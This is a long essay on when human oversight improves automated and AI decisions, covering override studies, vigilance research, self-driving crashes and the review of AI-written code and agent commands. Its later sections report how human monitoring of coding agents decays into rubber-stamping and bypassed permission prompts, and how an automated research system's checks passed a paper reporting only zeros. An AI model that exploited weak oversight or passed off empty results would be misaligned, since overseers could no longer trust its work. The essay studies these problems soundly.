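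A cleaner experiment comes from car lending, though it also did not test overrides. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2020) studied 140,000 car loan applications that a lender had randomly assigned to human underwriters or an algorithm. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit each and had a 6.8% lower incidence of default. According to the abstract of the published version (2024), people and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but human performance fell sharply on riskier and more complex loans while the algorithm's stayed fairly stable. These results conflict with the common advice to automate easy cases and give hard ones to people.

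Random assignment gave both sides similar applicants, so the difference comes from how they decided. The comparison does not show what happened to refused applicants, and a lender can raise its profit per loan by lending less. The underwriters may also have had little room to use their expertise, because the lender gave them guidelines for valuing risk factors such as credit scores and income (Jansen, Shams and Nguyen, *Rise of the Machines*, supplement). The gap was widest near cut-offs where the underwriters' interests were most likely to conflict with the lender's, so their incentives may have been part of the problem.

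The algorithm's advantage may also depend on the economy staying the same. Khoei compares loans just above certain credit-score thresholds, where lenders mostly automated underwriting, with loans just below them, where people did more of it. The loans above the thresholds did better before the COVID-19 pandemic, but those below did better afterwards. The bank in the earlier example ran this risk when a recession made its scores out of date. The comparison isn't randomised and covers one very unusual shock, but a study of a stable period could not have found this reversal.

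### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

The best evidence that people can catch a machine's errors on the job comes from a fault in a risk-scoring tool used by the child abuse and neglect hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The hotline's call screeners decide whether to send an investigator. In August 2016, the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. It later discovered that a fault had caused some scores to be calculated from wrong data, often a zero where there should have been a history.

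De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the scores should have been and analysed 11,802 referrals. With a correct score for every call, they could check the screeners' decisions whether or not anyone investigated, which largely avoids the selective labels problem. However, the correct score is still a prediction and may be wrong about a particular child.

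The screeners relied on more than the displayed scores. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent an investigator in almost 60% of the cases where the score was too low, and in around 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other families they visited. So the screeners seem to have found families who needed attention but whose scores were too low.

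Screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. The county gave the riskiest calls a "mandatory" label, so screeners needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. They investigated 66% of the calls with this label and 57% of those that had it by mistake. Some of the families in these mislabeled calls may have needed a visit anyway, but the wrong label probably also sent investigators to some that didn't.

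Unlike the score, the screeners could draw on the call itself and on the county's records, which still held the correct history. Much of what they did was therefore to notice that the score was based on bad data, which is different from predicting better than a score that works properly. They had also learned to read those records before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether people hired afterwards would do as well.

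The screeners also took the score into account. After they began receiving it, they still investigated about 45% of calls, but they chose more of the high-risk ones. The share of investigated calls in which the family was already receiving services or began to receive them rose from 37% to 44%. Combining the score with the screeners' judgment probably improved on their judgment alone, although this is a before-and-after comparison and other things may have changed.

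### Lenders, advisers and shop merchants

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) tested whether lenders do better if they can adjust a machine's recommendation. The experiment covered 428 trade creditors, which are firms that let their business customers pay later, and close to 500,000 borrowers. All the creditors used a platform that scored customers and recommended how much credit to give them. A random half also got a slider to move the recommended amount up or down, and were told to use it for their "expertise and private information".

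Creditors with the slider increased their departures from the recommendations by 18% more than the others did. Their portfolios also improved more, as measured by how promptly customers paid and by customers' later credit scores. But all of this improvement came from private companies with neither public accounts nor a social media presence. The slider made no detectable difference for any of the other groups of borrowers, which were defined by how much information was available about them.

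Selective labels are less of a problem here than in bail decisions, because a creditor usually keeps a customer and changes only the amount of credit. However, the experiment was short, and Costello sat on the advisory board of the company that runs the platform.

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied a retailer of replacement car parts whose merchants could override software that recommended what to stock. Overrides reduced profitability by nearly 6% overall. They raised it for products in their growth stage, when the software has little sales history to learn from, but lowered it for mature and declining products. A shop that stocks a product can see whether it sells, so an experiment that varies whether merchants may override avoids much of the selective labels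 problem.

Recent studies of lending also suggest that the value of an override depends on what the person knows. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used records from a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. According to the paper's slides, the company used only loan officers from 2016 to 2020 and only AI from 2021 to mid-2023, then brought the officers back to make decisions based on the AI's recommendations. The officers added more to profits when they used more "soft" information, meaning facts that don't fit neatly into a database, and less when their own interests conflicted with the company's.

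The researchers could see this information in the officers' written comments on the applications. A conference commentary, *Discussion*, lists business prospects, family support, referrals, and explanations of lawsuits or cash-flow problems. The bakery owner's school contract would count as a business prospect. The study did not randomly assign officers to use such information, so the loans they wrote more about may have differed in other ways.

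In a field experiment, Tian Lu encouraged loan officers to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically. He told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026) that they made more accurate and fairer decisions than when they were left to accept the recommendations automatically. This is encouraging, because their corrections must have outweighed any correct decisions they wrongly reversed. Together with Hoffman and colleagues' finding that recruiters who made more exceptions did worse, it also suggests that the number of overrides is a poor guide to their quality.

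People may also improve outcomes without improving the decision. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a study with a large European savings bank that gave some customers investment advice from an AI and others advice on which a human banker had the final say. The bankers' involvement did not make the advice worse. Customers followed it more often than the pure AI advice, especially for riskier investments, and ended up better off financially. The follow-up analysis suggests that they did so because a person's involvement made the advice more appealing, not because they thought it was more accurate. If customers can refuse good advice, having a person deliver it may be worth paying for even if that person never changes it.

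### Information, feedback and incentives

Everyone in the four main studies of overrides had contextual information, yet only some of them used it well:

| Who could override | What they knew that the machine didn't | Feedback on their decisions | Legitimate aims beyond the main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail judges (Angelova and colleagues) | Full charges, housing, signs of mental illness | Could hear of released defendants who reoffended, but never how jailed ones would have behaved | None allowed by law |
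| Recruiters (Hoffman and colleagues) | Interviews and CVs | Generally did not supervise the people they hired | Productivity |
| Call screeners (De-Arteaga and colleagues) | The call itself and the correct records | Not reported | Saving scarce investigators for urgent cases |
| Trade creditors (Costello and colleagues) | Their own dealings with the customer | Customers' payments, recorded monthly | Future sales |

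Contextual information is not enough to ensure that an override improves a decision. The overrides that helped were mostly in cases where the machine's data were poor. Allegheny's scores were based on incomplete histories, the obscure companies had no public accounts, and the growing products had little sales history. The bail scores and the job test, by contrast, were based on facts that predict the outcome fairly well, and the extra information people had often misled them. Recruiters, for example, can easily read too much into an interview.

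This suggests that before overriding a prediction, the loan officer should ask whether the new fact would change it if the bank could add that fact to the data, rather than simply whether they know something extra. A firm handshake probably wouldn't change the prediction, but a signed contract with a school probably would, because it brings in money that the accounts don't yet show.

The evidence on feedback is weaker. The creditors could see within months whether a customer paid late, and they did well in some cases, while the recruiters rarely saw how their hires turned out and did badly. That fits the laboratory results on feedback, but the studies are too few and too different from one another to establish that feedback explains the difference. The judges' feedback was also one-sided. Everyone at the court may hear about it when a released defendant commits a violent crime, but nobody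 finds out when a jailed defendant would have behaved well. The selective labels problem therefore affects judges as well as researchers, and judges could become too strict as a result.

Judges may also be strict because they expect blame for a release that goes wrong. Albright used a natural experiment in which some bail judges got algorithmic recommendations and others did not. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common. Albright attributes this to judges expecting less blame for a mistake if the algorithm had recommended leniency. If she is right, some overrides that are stricter than the recommendation reflect fear of blame more than a different view of the defendant.

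### When an override serves another aim

Defenders of discretion can reply that, in the studies where people did badly, some overrides that look like errors by the researchers' measure may have been good decisions because people had other goals. The recruiter may have wanted faster workers, even if they left sooner, and the judge may have cared about something other than missed court dates.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) examines what happened when judges in Virginia began to see risk scores for people convicted of felonies. Defendants with high scores got longer sentences and those with low scores got shorter ones, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges kept giving lenient sentences to young people, who are among the most likely to reoffend. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency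 because they consider young people less to blame. A study that measured only reoffending would count this leniency as a prediction error, even though the judges may have known the risk.

The same reply is much weaker for bail in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied. The law there tells judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so punishment and sympathy are not legitimate reasons to depart from the score. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, to allow for judges who care more about serious crimes than about missed hearings, 91% of the judges still did worse than the score. The less accurate judges were not trading accuracy for racial fairness either. About a third of all judges produced smaller racial gaps in release than the score did, but the judges who were more accurate than the score also tended to be fairer.

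Recruiters who made more exceptions did not hire more productive people, at the firms where Hoffman and colleagues had records of each worker's hourly output. The data rule out a benefit of more than about 2% of a standard deviation in output for each standard deviation in the exception rate. Higher productivity, the most obvious justification for the exceptions, therefore fails, although the records cover only about a quarter of the workers and a recruiter might have valued something else, such as reliability.

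The trade creditors may have had good reason to override the model. When several lenders competed for the same customer, those with the override slider took on more credit risk than the control group, but their future sales orders also rose by more. The extra risk looks like poor judgment if the only measure is late payment, which the platform's model had learned to predict, but a supplier may sensibly accept some late payment to win business. Neither credit risk nor sales orders captures the profit from the extra sales, so these results don't show whether the overrides were worthwhile.

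The choice of measure can also make overrides look better than they are. In a parole study, *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) used the random assignment of parole officers to compare parolees near the score thresholds between supervision levels. When officers overrode the score and chose a higher level, reoffending fell. The officers may have recognised people who needed closer supervision, or closer supervision might reduce reoffending among almost anyone, in which case picking parolees at random would have worked as well. To show that the officers chose well, a study would have to find that the parolees they picked benefited more than others with the same score would have, and it would also have to count the cost of the closer supervision.

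## Can a person supervise a machine that is faster or almost always right?

Allegheny's call screeners could spot wrong risk scores partly because they had learned the job before the scores existed. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why such an advantage tends not to last. Designers automate a plant because they consider its operators slow and unreliable, but they leave the operators every task they can't work out how to automate. The operators then mostly watch the machine and take over when it fails.

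Taking over an automated plant is harder than running it all along. The operator has to work out what state the plant is in, usually when something unusual has happened, and has had little recent practice. Bainbridge pointed out that the first supervisors of automated plants had once run them by hand and relied on that experience, which their successors would never get. She also doubted that a person could check a computer that weighs more variables and decides faster. The person can't follow each decision in time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. She concluded that the most reliable systems, which hardly ever need a person to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

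She argued from industrial experience and did not test her claims. But other researchers have tested her two main assumptions: that people stop noticing failures when failures are rare, and that they lose skills they don't use.

### Looking for errors that almost never come

Norman Mackworth studied attention for the Royal Air Force during the Second World War because radar operators were missing submarines late in their watches. In his experiments, published as *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), people watched a pointer for two hours as it moved round a blank dial in small steps and occasionally jumped twice as far. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and over a quarter in each later half-hour. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

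Rarity also causes misses without a long watch. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, much like someone screening baggage. They varied how often there was a tool to find:

| Share of images with a tool | Share of tools missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

People learn to stop looking sooner when "nothing here" is nearly always the right answer. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) objected in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that many missed targets were slips by people who had got used to pressing one key. The effect mostly disappeared when they let people correct their last answer. Later experiments by Wolfe's group with more realistic baggage images still found the effect when corrections were allowed, so slips can't be the whole explanation.

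Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to a hospital's ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of those cancers, compared with 12% when they read the same mammograms as a batch.

This makes a reviewer less useful, but it doesn't by itself make a better machine more dangerous. Suppose people catch a machine's errors at the rates in the baggage experiment. If the machine errs in 10% of cases, reviewers miss 16% of the errors, which leaves 1.6 errors in every 100 cases. If it errs in 1% of cases, they miss 30%, which leaves 0.3. A machine that makes one tenth as many errors therefore still leaves only about one fifth as many after review. Searchers who rarely see a target also raise fewer false alarms, so reviewers wrongly reverse fewer correct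 decisions, which partly makes up for the additional errors they miss.

Airports try to counter the effect by inserting fake weapons into the images that screeners see. A bank could similarly slip known mistakes into the loan officer's queue, which would also let it measure how many she catches. She would have to spend time on fake cases, and the bank would have to make sure that no fake decision goes out.

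### What happens to skill

*Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) reviews 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors* and lists skill decay among the long-term effects of automation. People who rely on a system lose their knowledge of the process through inactivity, and then struggle to react when the system fails. But much of this research concerns cockpits and control rooms, and Vu and colleagues question how far it applies to office work.

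The evidence from cockpits is more reassuring than Bainbridge's argument implies. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying had held up fairly well, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking tasks that a supervisor must be able to do, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

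The best-known medical study is *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish centres introduced an AI that highlights possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The study compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

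That would be a serious loss if the AI caused it, but the study can't establish that it did. There was no comparison group of doctors who never got the AI, so anything else that changed between the two periods could be responsible. For example, the centres became much busier. Total examinations, including those with the AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and hurried doctors find less. With the AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided before it was introduced. Since the AI normally raises detection, this suggests that later patients had fewer adenomas or that the doctors had less time, although a loss of skill large enough to outweigh the AI's help would produce the same result.

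Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for a highlighted box and searched less actively when there wasn't one. Such a habit is probably easier to reverse than a loss of skill. A convincing follow-up would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the AI, then test both groups without it at intervals to see whether any lost performance returns.

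Even if the loss of skill is real, it has to be weighed against what the AI adds. Soleymanjahi and colleagues (2024) pooled 44 randomised trials and found that the AI raised detection from 36.7% to 44.7% of patients. A hospital that always uses the AI may therefore benefit overall. The loss matters when the AI is unavailable, and when the hospital relies on the doctor to catch what the AI misses.

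In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes a related result from his own research. Systems that gave people direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time than systems that helped them deliberate. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. This habit also forms during use, so a short trial before deployment would miss it.

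### The safety driver in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to watch and take over if necessary, so she was a human on the loop. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last few seconds:

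| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg but doesn't recognise her as a pedestrian |
| 1.2 | It recognises that a collision is imminent, and a built-in one-second delay against unnecessary hard braking begins |
| 0.2 | It sounds an alert and starts to slow the car |
| 0.02 | The safety driver takes the wheel |

The safety driver had been looking down at her phone until about a second before the impact. The NTSB's 2019 report found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named her inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor supervision of its safety drivers and its failure to deal with their "automation complacency". Uber had cut the crew from two people to one some months earlier, which left nobody to notice that the driver wasn't watching.

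Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. Volvo, which built the car, simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. So Uber had turned off an automatic safeguard that would probably have worked, and relied on a person to do the same job. The driver did fail, but Mackworth's results made such a failure quite predictable.

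### Why sharing control can be worse than either extreme

Let m be the number of dangerous failures per mile that a self-driving system makes, and c the share of them that the driver catches. The crash rate is then m(1 − c). An improvement in the machine lowers m, but it also gives the driver less reason to watch, which lowers c. With some invented numbers:

| Dangerous failures | Share the driver catches | Resulting crashes |
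|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 miles | 99.9% | One per 1,000,000 miles |
| One per 10,000 miles | 98% | One per 500,000 miles |
| One per 100,000 miles | 50% | One per 200,000 miles |
| One per 1,000,000 miles | No driver | One per 1,000,000 miles |

Americans have a police-reported crash about once every 500,000 miles. In this example, the supervised car in the third row is more dangerous than ordinary driving, even though its machine is 100 times better than the one in the first row. Removing the driver from that car would make it even more dangerous. Full automation is safer than shared control only if the machine is good enough to do without a driver, as in the last row.

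The result depends on how steeply attention falls. In the baggage experiment, the miss rate rose more slowly than the number of targets fell, so total misses still went down. A driver may do worse because she can look away for minutes at a time, then have only a few seconds to understand the situation and act when the machine fails. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to take back control when there was no emergency, and they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 45 miles per hour, a car covers about 38 metres in 1.9 seconds and over 500 metres in 25.7.

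Attention also seems to fall with practice. Researchers at the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety followed 20 drivers who used lane-centring and adaptive cruise control for a month. By the end, drivers using both systems were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. Google gave some of its employees an early system for automated highway driving and filmed them napping and putting on make-up at speed. It then abandoned the idea of a car that hands control back to a driver, and its self-driving project became Waymo, which builds cars that need no driver.

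There is less evidence that shared control causes more crashes. In 2024 the same institute found little sign that systems which steer and brake under a driver's supervision prevent crashes, but it also didn't find that they cause many. Some of these cars now monitor the driver's eyes and sound a warning, which may keep c from falling as far as it does in the table.

### Driverless cars and remote helpers

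In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared the crash rates of Waymo cars that had nobody in the driver's seat with those of human drivers in the same cities. The Waymo cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian. Waymo employees wrote the paper, but it was peer reviewed, and others can check the raw crash counts because companies in the United States must report such crashes to the federal regulator. The figures for human drivers depend more on the judgement of the analysts, who had to correct for crashes that people don't report.

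The data run to January 2025, and the fleet and its software have changed since. They are also too limited to show whether the cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. At the average American rate, human drivers would cause fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no more deadly than human drivers.

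This is good evidence that a machine alone (M) can beat a person alone (H) at city driving. It doesn't show that a Waymo car with a safety driver would do worse than one without, but going by Waymo's figures, the safety driver would have very few serious crashes left to prevent.

People still help these cars from a distance. When a Waymo car can't interpret a scene, such as a road partly closed for repairs, it sends a question to a remote worker, who answers or suggests a route. The car's software keeps control and determines how to use the answer. This is selective automation, and it works because the car can usually slow down or stop while it waits, so the worker doesn't have to react within a second.

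But stopping isn't always safe. In October 2023, another driver's car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, misclassified the collision, and pulled over as its programming required, dragging her about 20 feet. A remote helper could not have prevented this, because the car didn't classify the situation as one needing help and acted too quickly for anyone to stop it.

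Remote helpers can also become a bottleneck. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead traffic lights. The cars could treat these as four-way stops, but sometimes they asked a person to confirm first. The requests all came at once, and some cars blocked streets while they waited. A company that staffs for an average day will have too few people when every machine has the same problem.

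### Reviewing code that machines write

Software companies have the same shortage of people every day. A programmer who wants to change a program usually submits a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a colleague should read before they take effect. AI agents can now write pull requests far faster than colleagues can read them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached the target in the tenth month, when the average active developer submitted 44 pull requests, up from 21 in early 2025. Because more people were also submitting, total volume rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold.

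Over the study period, the share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Combining these percentages with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of where the reviewers' attention went:

| For every 100 pull requests at the start | Start | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
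| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but almost all the additional ones got a silent approval or no human review. The median reviewer still commented about three times a month, while the number of silent approvals doubled. Some silent approvals must come from people who read the code carefully and found nothing wrong. But the median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, and it is hard to believe that reviewers read twice as many changes with the same care.

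The expected harm did not show up in the data. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change stayed about flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Automated review grew from about 19% of pull requests to about 84%, so machines may have caught what people no longer looked for, or the human reviews that disappeared may never have caught much. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss outages, hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain, and that developers chose when to start using AI. Review also teaches colleagues how the program works. If the company loses that knowledge, it may not notice until somebody has to repair a failure that the AI can't, which was also Bainbridge's worry.

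Open-source projects show a similar but less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI-related projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, so a small number of very active people probably account for it. Among contributors who run fleets of agents, the review rate dropped below 30%. But these contributors were already atypical in early 2024, before the analysis found any AI-written changes, when their rate was only about 50%.

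*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most changes written by a person and an AI together closed without any explicit review. Among these changes, contributors who owned little of the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, the reverse of the pattern for changes that people wrote alone. This is worrying because a newcomer's work with an AI probably needs review the most.

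People take longer to review AI-written code than human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. Using AI to help with reviews may not make it easier to keep up. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers said that AI review improved quality and speed, but those who used it reported no less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. This is only a correlation, and the teams with the most to review may be the ones that adopted it. Some companies have stopped human review altogether. StrongDM, for example, instructs its agents that people must not review the code.

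### Approving every step

Coding agents also run commands, some of which can delete files or send data elsewhere. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, used to request permission by default before each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93% of these requests and that many eventually stopped paying attention to what they were approving. The approval rate had risen to 97% by August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). As with the Durham police officers who usually followed the risk score, frequent agreement alone doesn't show that people are careless.

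In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid software testers each received one permission request for a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. They refused 143 of the commands (13.6%). A classifier, a separate AI that sorts commands into safe and dangerous, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

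The testers added little to the classifier. They stopped only 6 commands that it let through. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, but a person would have had to read every request.

The experiment may make people look worse than they are. Anthropic published it to justify replacing the permission requests with the classifier. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command did damage. Those who reached 50 requests in a session may have clicked quickly from the start, so fatigue may not explain the fall from 17% to 5%. Anthropic also doesn't say how many safe commands the people and the classifier each refused, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Even so, a person who misses six dangerous commands in seven is a very poor safeguard, and correcting for these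 problems would probably not turn a 13.6% detection rate into a good one.

Data from real use point the same way but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose which mode to work in, and an AI graded the harm.

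Constant requests also annoy people into turning the safeguard off. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point bypassed the permission system or turned off approval requests for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Requesting approval less often protects people more if it means they leave the safeguard on.

As users gain experience with AI agents, they move from approving actions in advance (being in the loop) to monitoring the agent and interrupting it when needed (being on the loop). The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* cites an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for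 new users. At Anthropic itself, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled, according to Anthropic. The model improved over those months, so the drop in interventions probably didn't cause the better results.

### Which interventions helped

The same users who approved 97% of permission requests rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work. Reviewing plans is a better use of a person's attention than reviewing commands, because there are few plans, nothing has happened yet, and the user has contextual information that the agent can only guess at, namely what they want. Judging a single shell command takes technical knowledge that the agent usually has too. In Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 sessions, people made most of the planning decisions and the agent made most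 of the execution decisions, and sessions succeeded more often when the user knew the subject well.

Longer tasks still seem to need human involvement while they are under way. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. The figure covers only successful tasks, so it doesn't show how often an intervention failed to rescue a task or caused one to fail that would otherwise have succeeded.

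Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearchClaw*, compared different amounts of intervention directly. Their system takes a research idea through 23 stages, from a literature search to a finished paper, and they ran it on 10 machine-learning topics with seven schedules of human input. A paper counted as accepted if it scored at least 5 out of 10. The paper gives acceptance rates among completed runs, which work out as follows:

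| Schedule | Stages with human input | Completed papers | Average score | Accepted, out of 10 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8 | 4.0 | 2 |
| Three fixed checkpoints | 3 | 10 | 5.0 | 5 |
| Before the experiment only | 3 | 8 | 4.3 | 3 |
| After the experiment only | 3 | 6 | 5.1 | 3 |
| Six key decisions | 6 | 8 | 7.3 | 7 |
| Every phase boundary | 8 | 7 | 4.9 | 3 |
| Every stage | 23 | 10 | 5.2 | 5 |

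On one topic, a person helped by noticing that the experiment didn't answer the question. The system was supposed to compare ways of testing a model on small datasets. Without human input, it reported a result of zero for all eight methods, and its automatic checks let the paper through because the zeros were real measurements. With human input at the six key decisions, the instructions included a check that the methods gave different results, and the final paper contained a usable comparison.

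Liu and colleagues conclude that a few targeted interventions beat both full automation and approval at every stage. They may be right, but the evidence is weak. With 10 topics, the difference between 7 accepted papers and 5 could easily be chance. The researchers also scripted the "human" input in advance, so the experiment can't test whether people get tired or bored, which is the main reason to expect constant approval to fail.

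The result for approval at every stage is odd for another reason. According to the paper, every schedule received the same input at the stages it covered. Approval at every stage therefore included all six useful interventions, plus 17 others that were mostly bare approvals. If those approvals had no effect, the scores should have been about the same, but they were 2 points lower even on matched topics. The researchers suggest that the approvals added noise. Either a bare approval changed what the system did next, or much of the difference is luck.

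The system can also decide when to pause for a person. It pauses more often at stages where the researcher has frequently overridden it, and less often where the researcher has nearly always approved. This is sensible if the researcher thought about each approval. But a tired person approves nearly everything, and a system that learns from those approvals will stop consulting people at the stages where they no longer check its work. Before relying on the approval record, the designer would need to plant some known errors and see whether anyone rejects them.

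## Why require a person even where accuracy does not improve?

If a bank's software makes better lending decisions than its officers, accuracy alone gives the bank no reason to keep the officers involved. Many governments want a person involved in important decisions anyway. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among those that have endorsed a right to have a person with final authority review such decisions.

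In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the law professor Huq (2020) rejects each of the usual arguments for such a right as a general justification. He writes mainly about decisions by the state, such as who gets benefits or bail. He tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead, meaning roughly that the system doesn't rely on flawed data and meets ordinary performance standards. This is looser than the statistical meaning of calibration.

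### Being heard and getting reasons

One argument for requiring a person is that respect demands a hearing. On this view, someone facing a decision that could change her life should be able to put her case to somebody who understands it and get reasons she can dispute, even if this won't change the result. A more practical argument is that she may know something the file leaves out. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious official looked into it.

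Huq doubts that treating people with respect requires a human decision-maker. A benefit claimant may find it more humiliating to have a hurried official examine her failings than to deal with a machine, and a criminal court can be as baffling to a defendant as any algorithm. He suggests that the wish for a human decision-maker may be little more than an "aesthetic preference", which the next generation may not share.

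He answers the practical version by arguing that officials can't easily tell people like Catherine Taylor from those the machine rightly refused who now offer a false story. Whether someone appeals may also depend more on wealth and education than on the strength of their case. He would rather spend the money on auditing the system and correcting its data, which also helps people who never appeal.

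That is a good argument against reviewing every case, but a weaker one against appeals. An audit might reveal that a bank's software refuses too many bakeries, but not that one of them has just won a school contract, because the contract isn't in the data. In the British appeal scheme for small-business loans, most successful appeals depended on better information from the borrower. But a language model could now read the bakery owner's letter about the contract, so she may need a way to submit new facts more than a person to read them.

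A person's signature also doesn't guarantee that a person did the reasoning. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada for software to draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and documents. A human referee would review each draft and sign or revise it. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee could hardly read a hearing transcript in five minutes, so claimants might get reasons that no person had thought through.

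### Someone to answer for the decision

When a decision does harm, somebody should have to explain it, put it right and face the consequences. Nobody can sack or prosecute a piece of software, so victims may find that no one is responsible.

Appointing a reviewer provides accountability only if the reviewer has real control. After the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable, despite its poor supervision of its drivers, but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled. *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability*, published by Tech Policy Press, raises similar doubts about relying on human review.

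The law could instead make the firm liable for the harm, whether a person or a machine made the decision. The firm would then have a reason to pay for reviewers only where they prevent errors. But liability depends on victims discovering the error. Someone wrongly refused a loan will rarely find out that she would have repaid it, so regulators would still need audits to catch such mistakes.

### Aims that the machine leaves out

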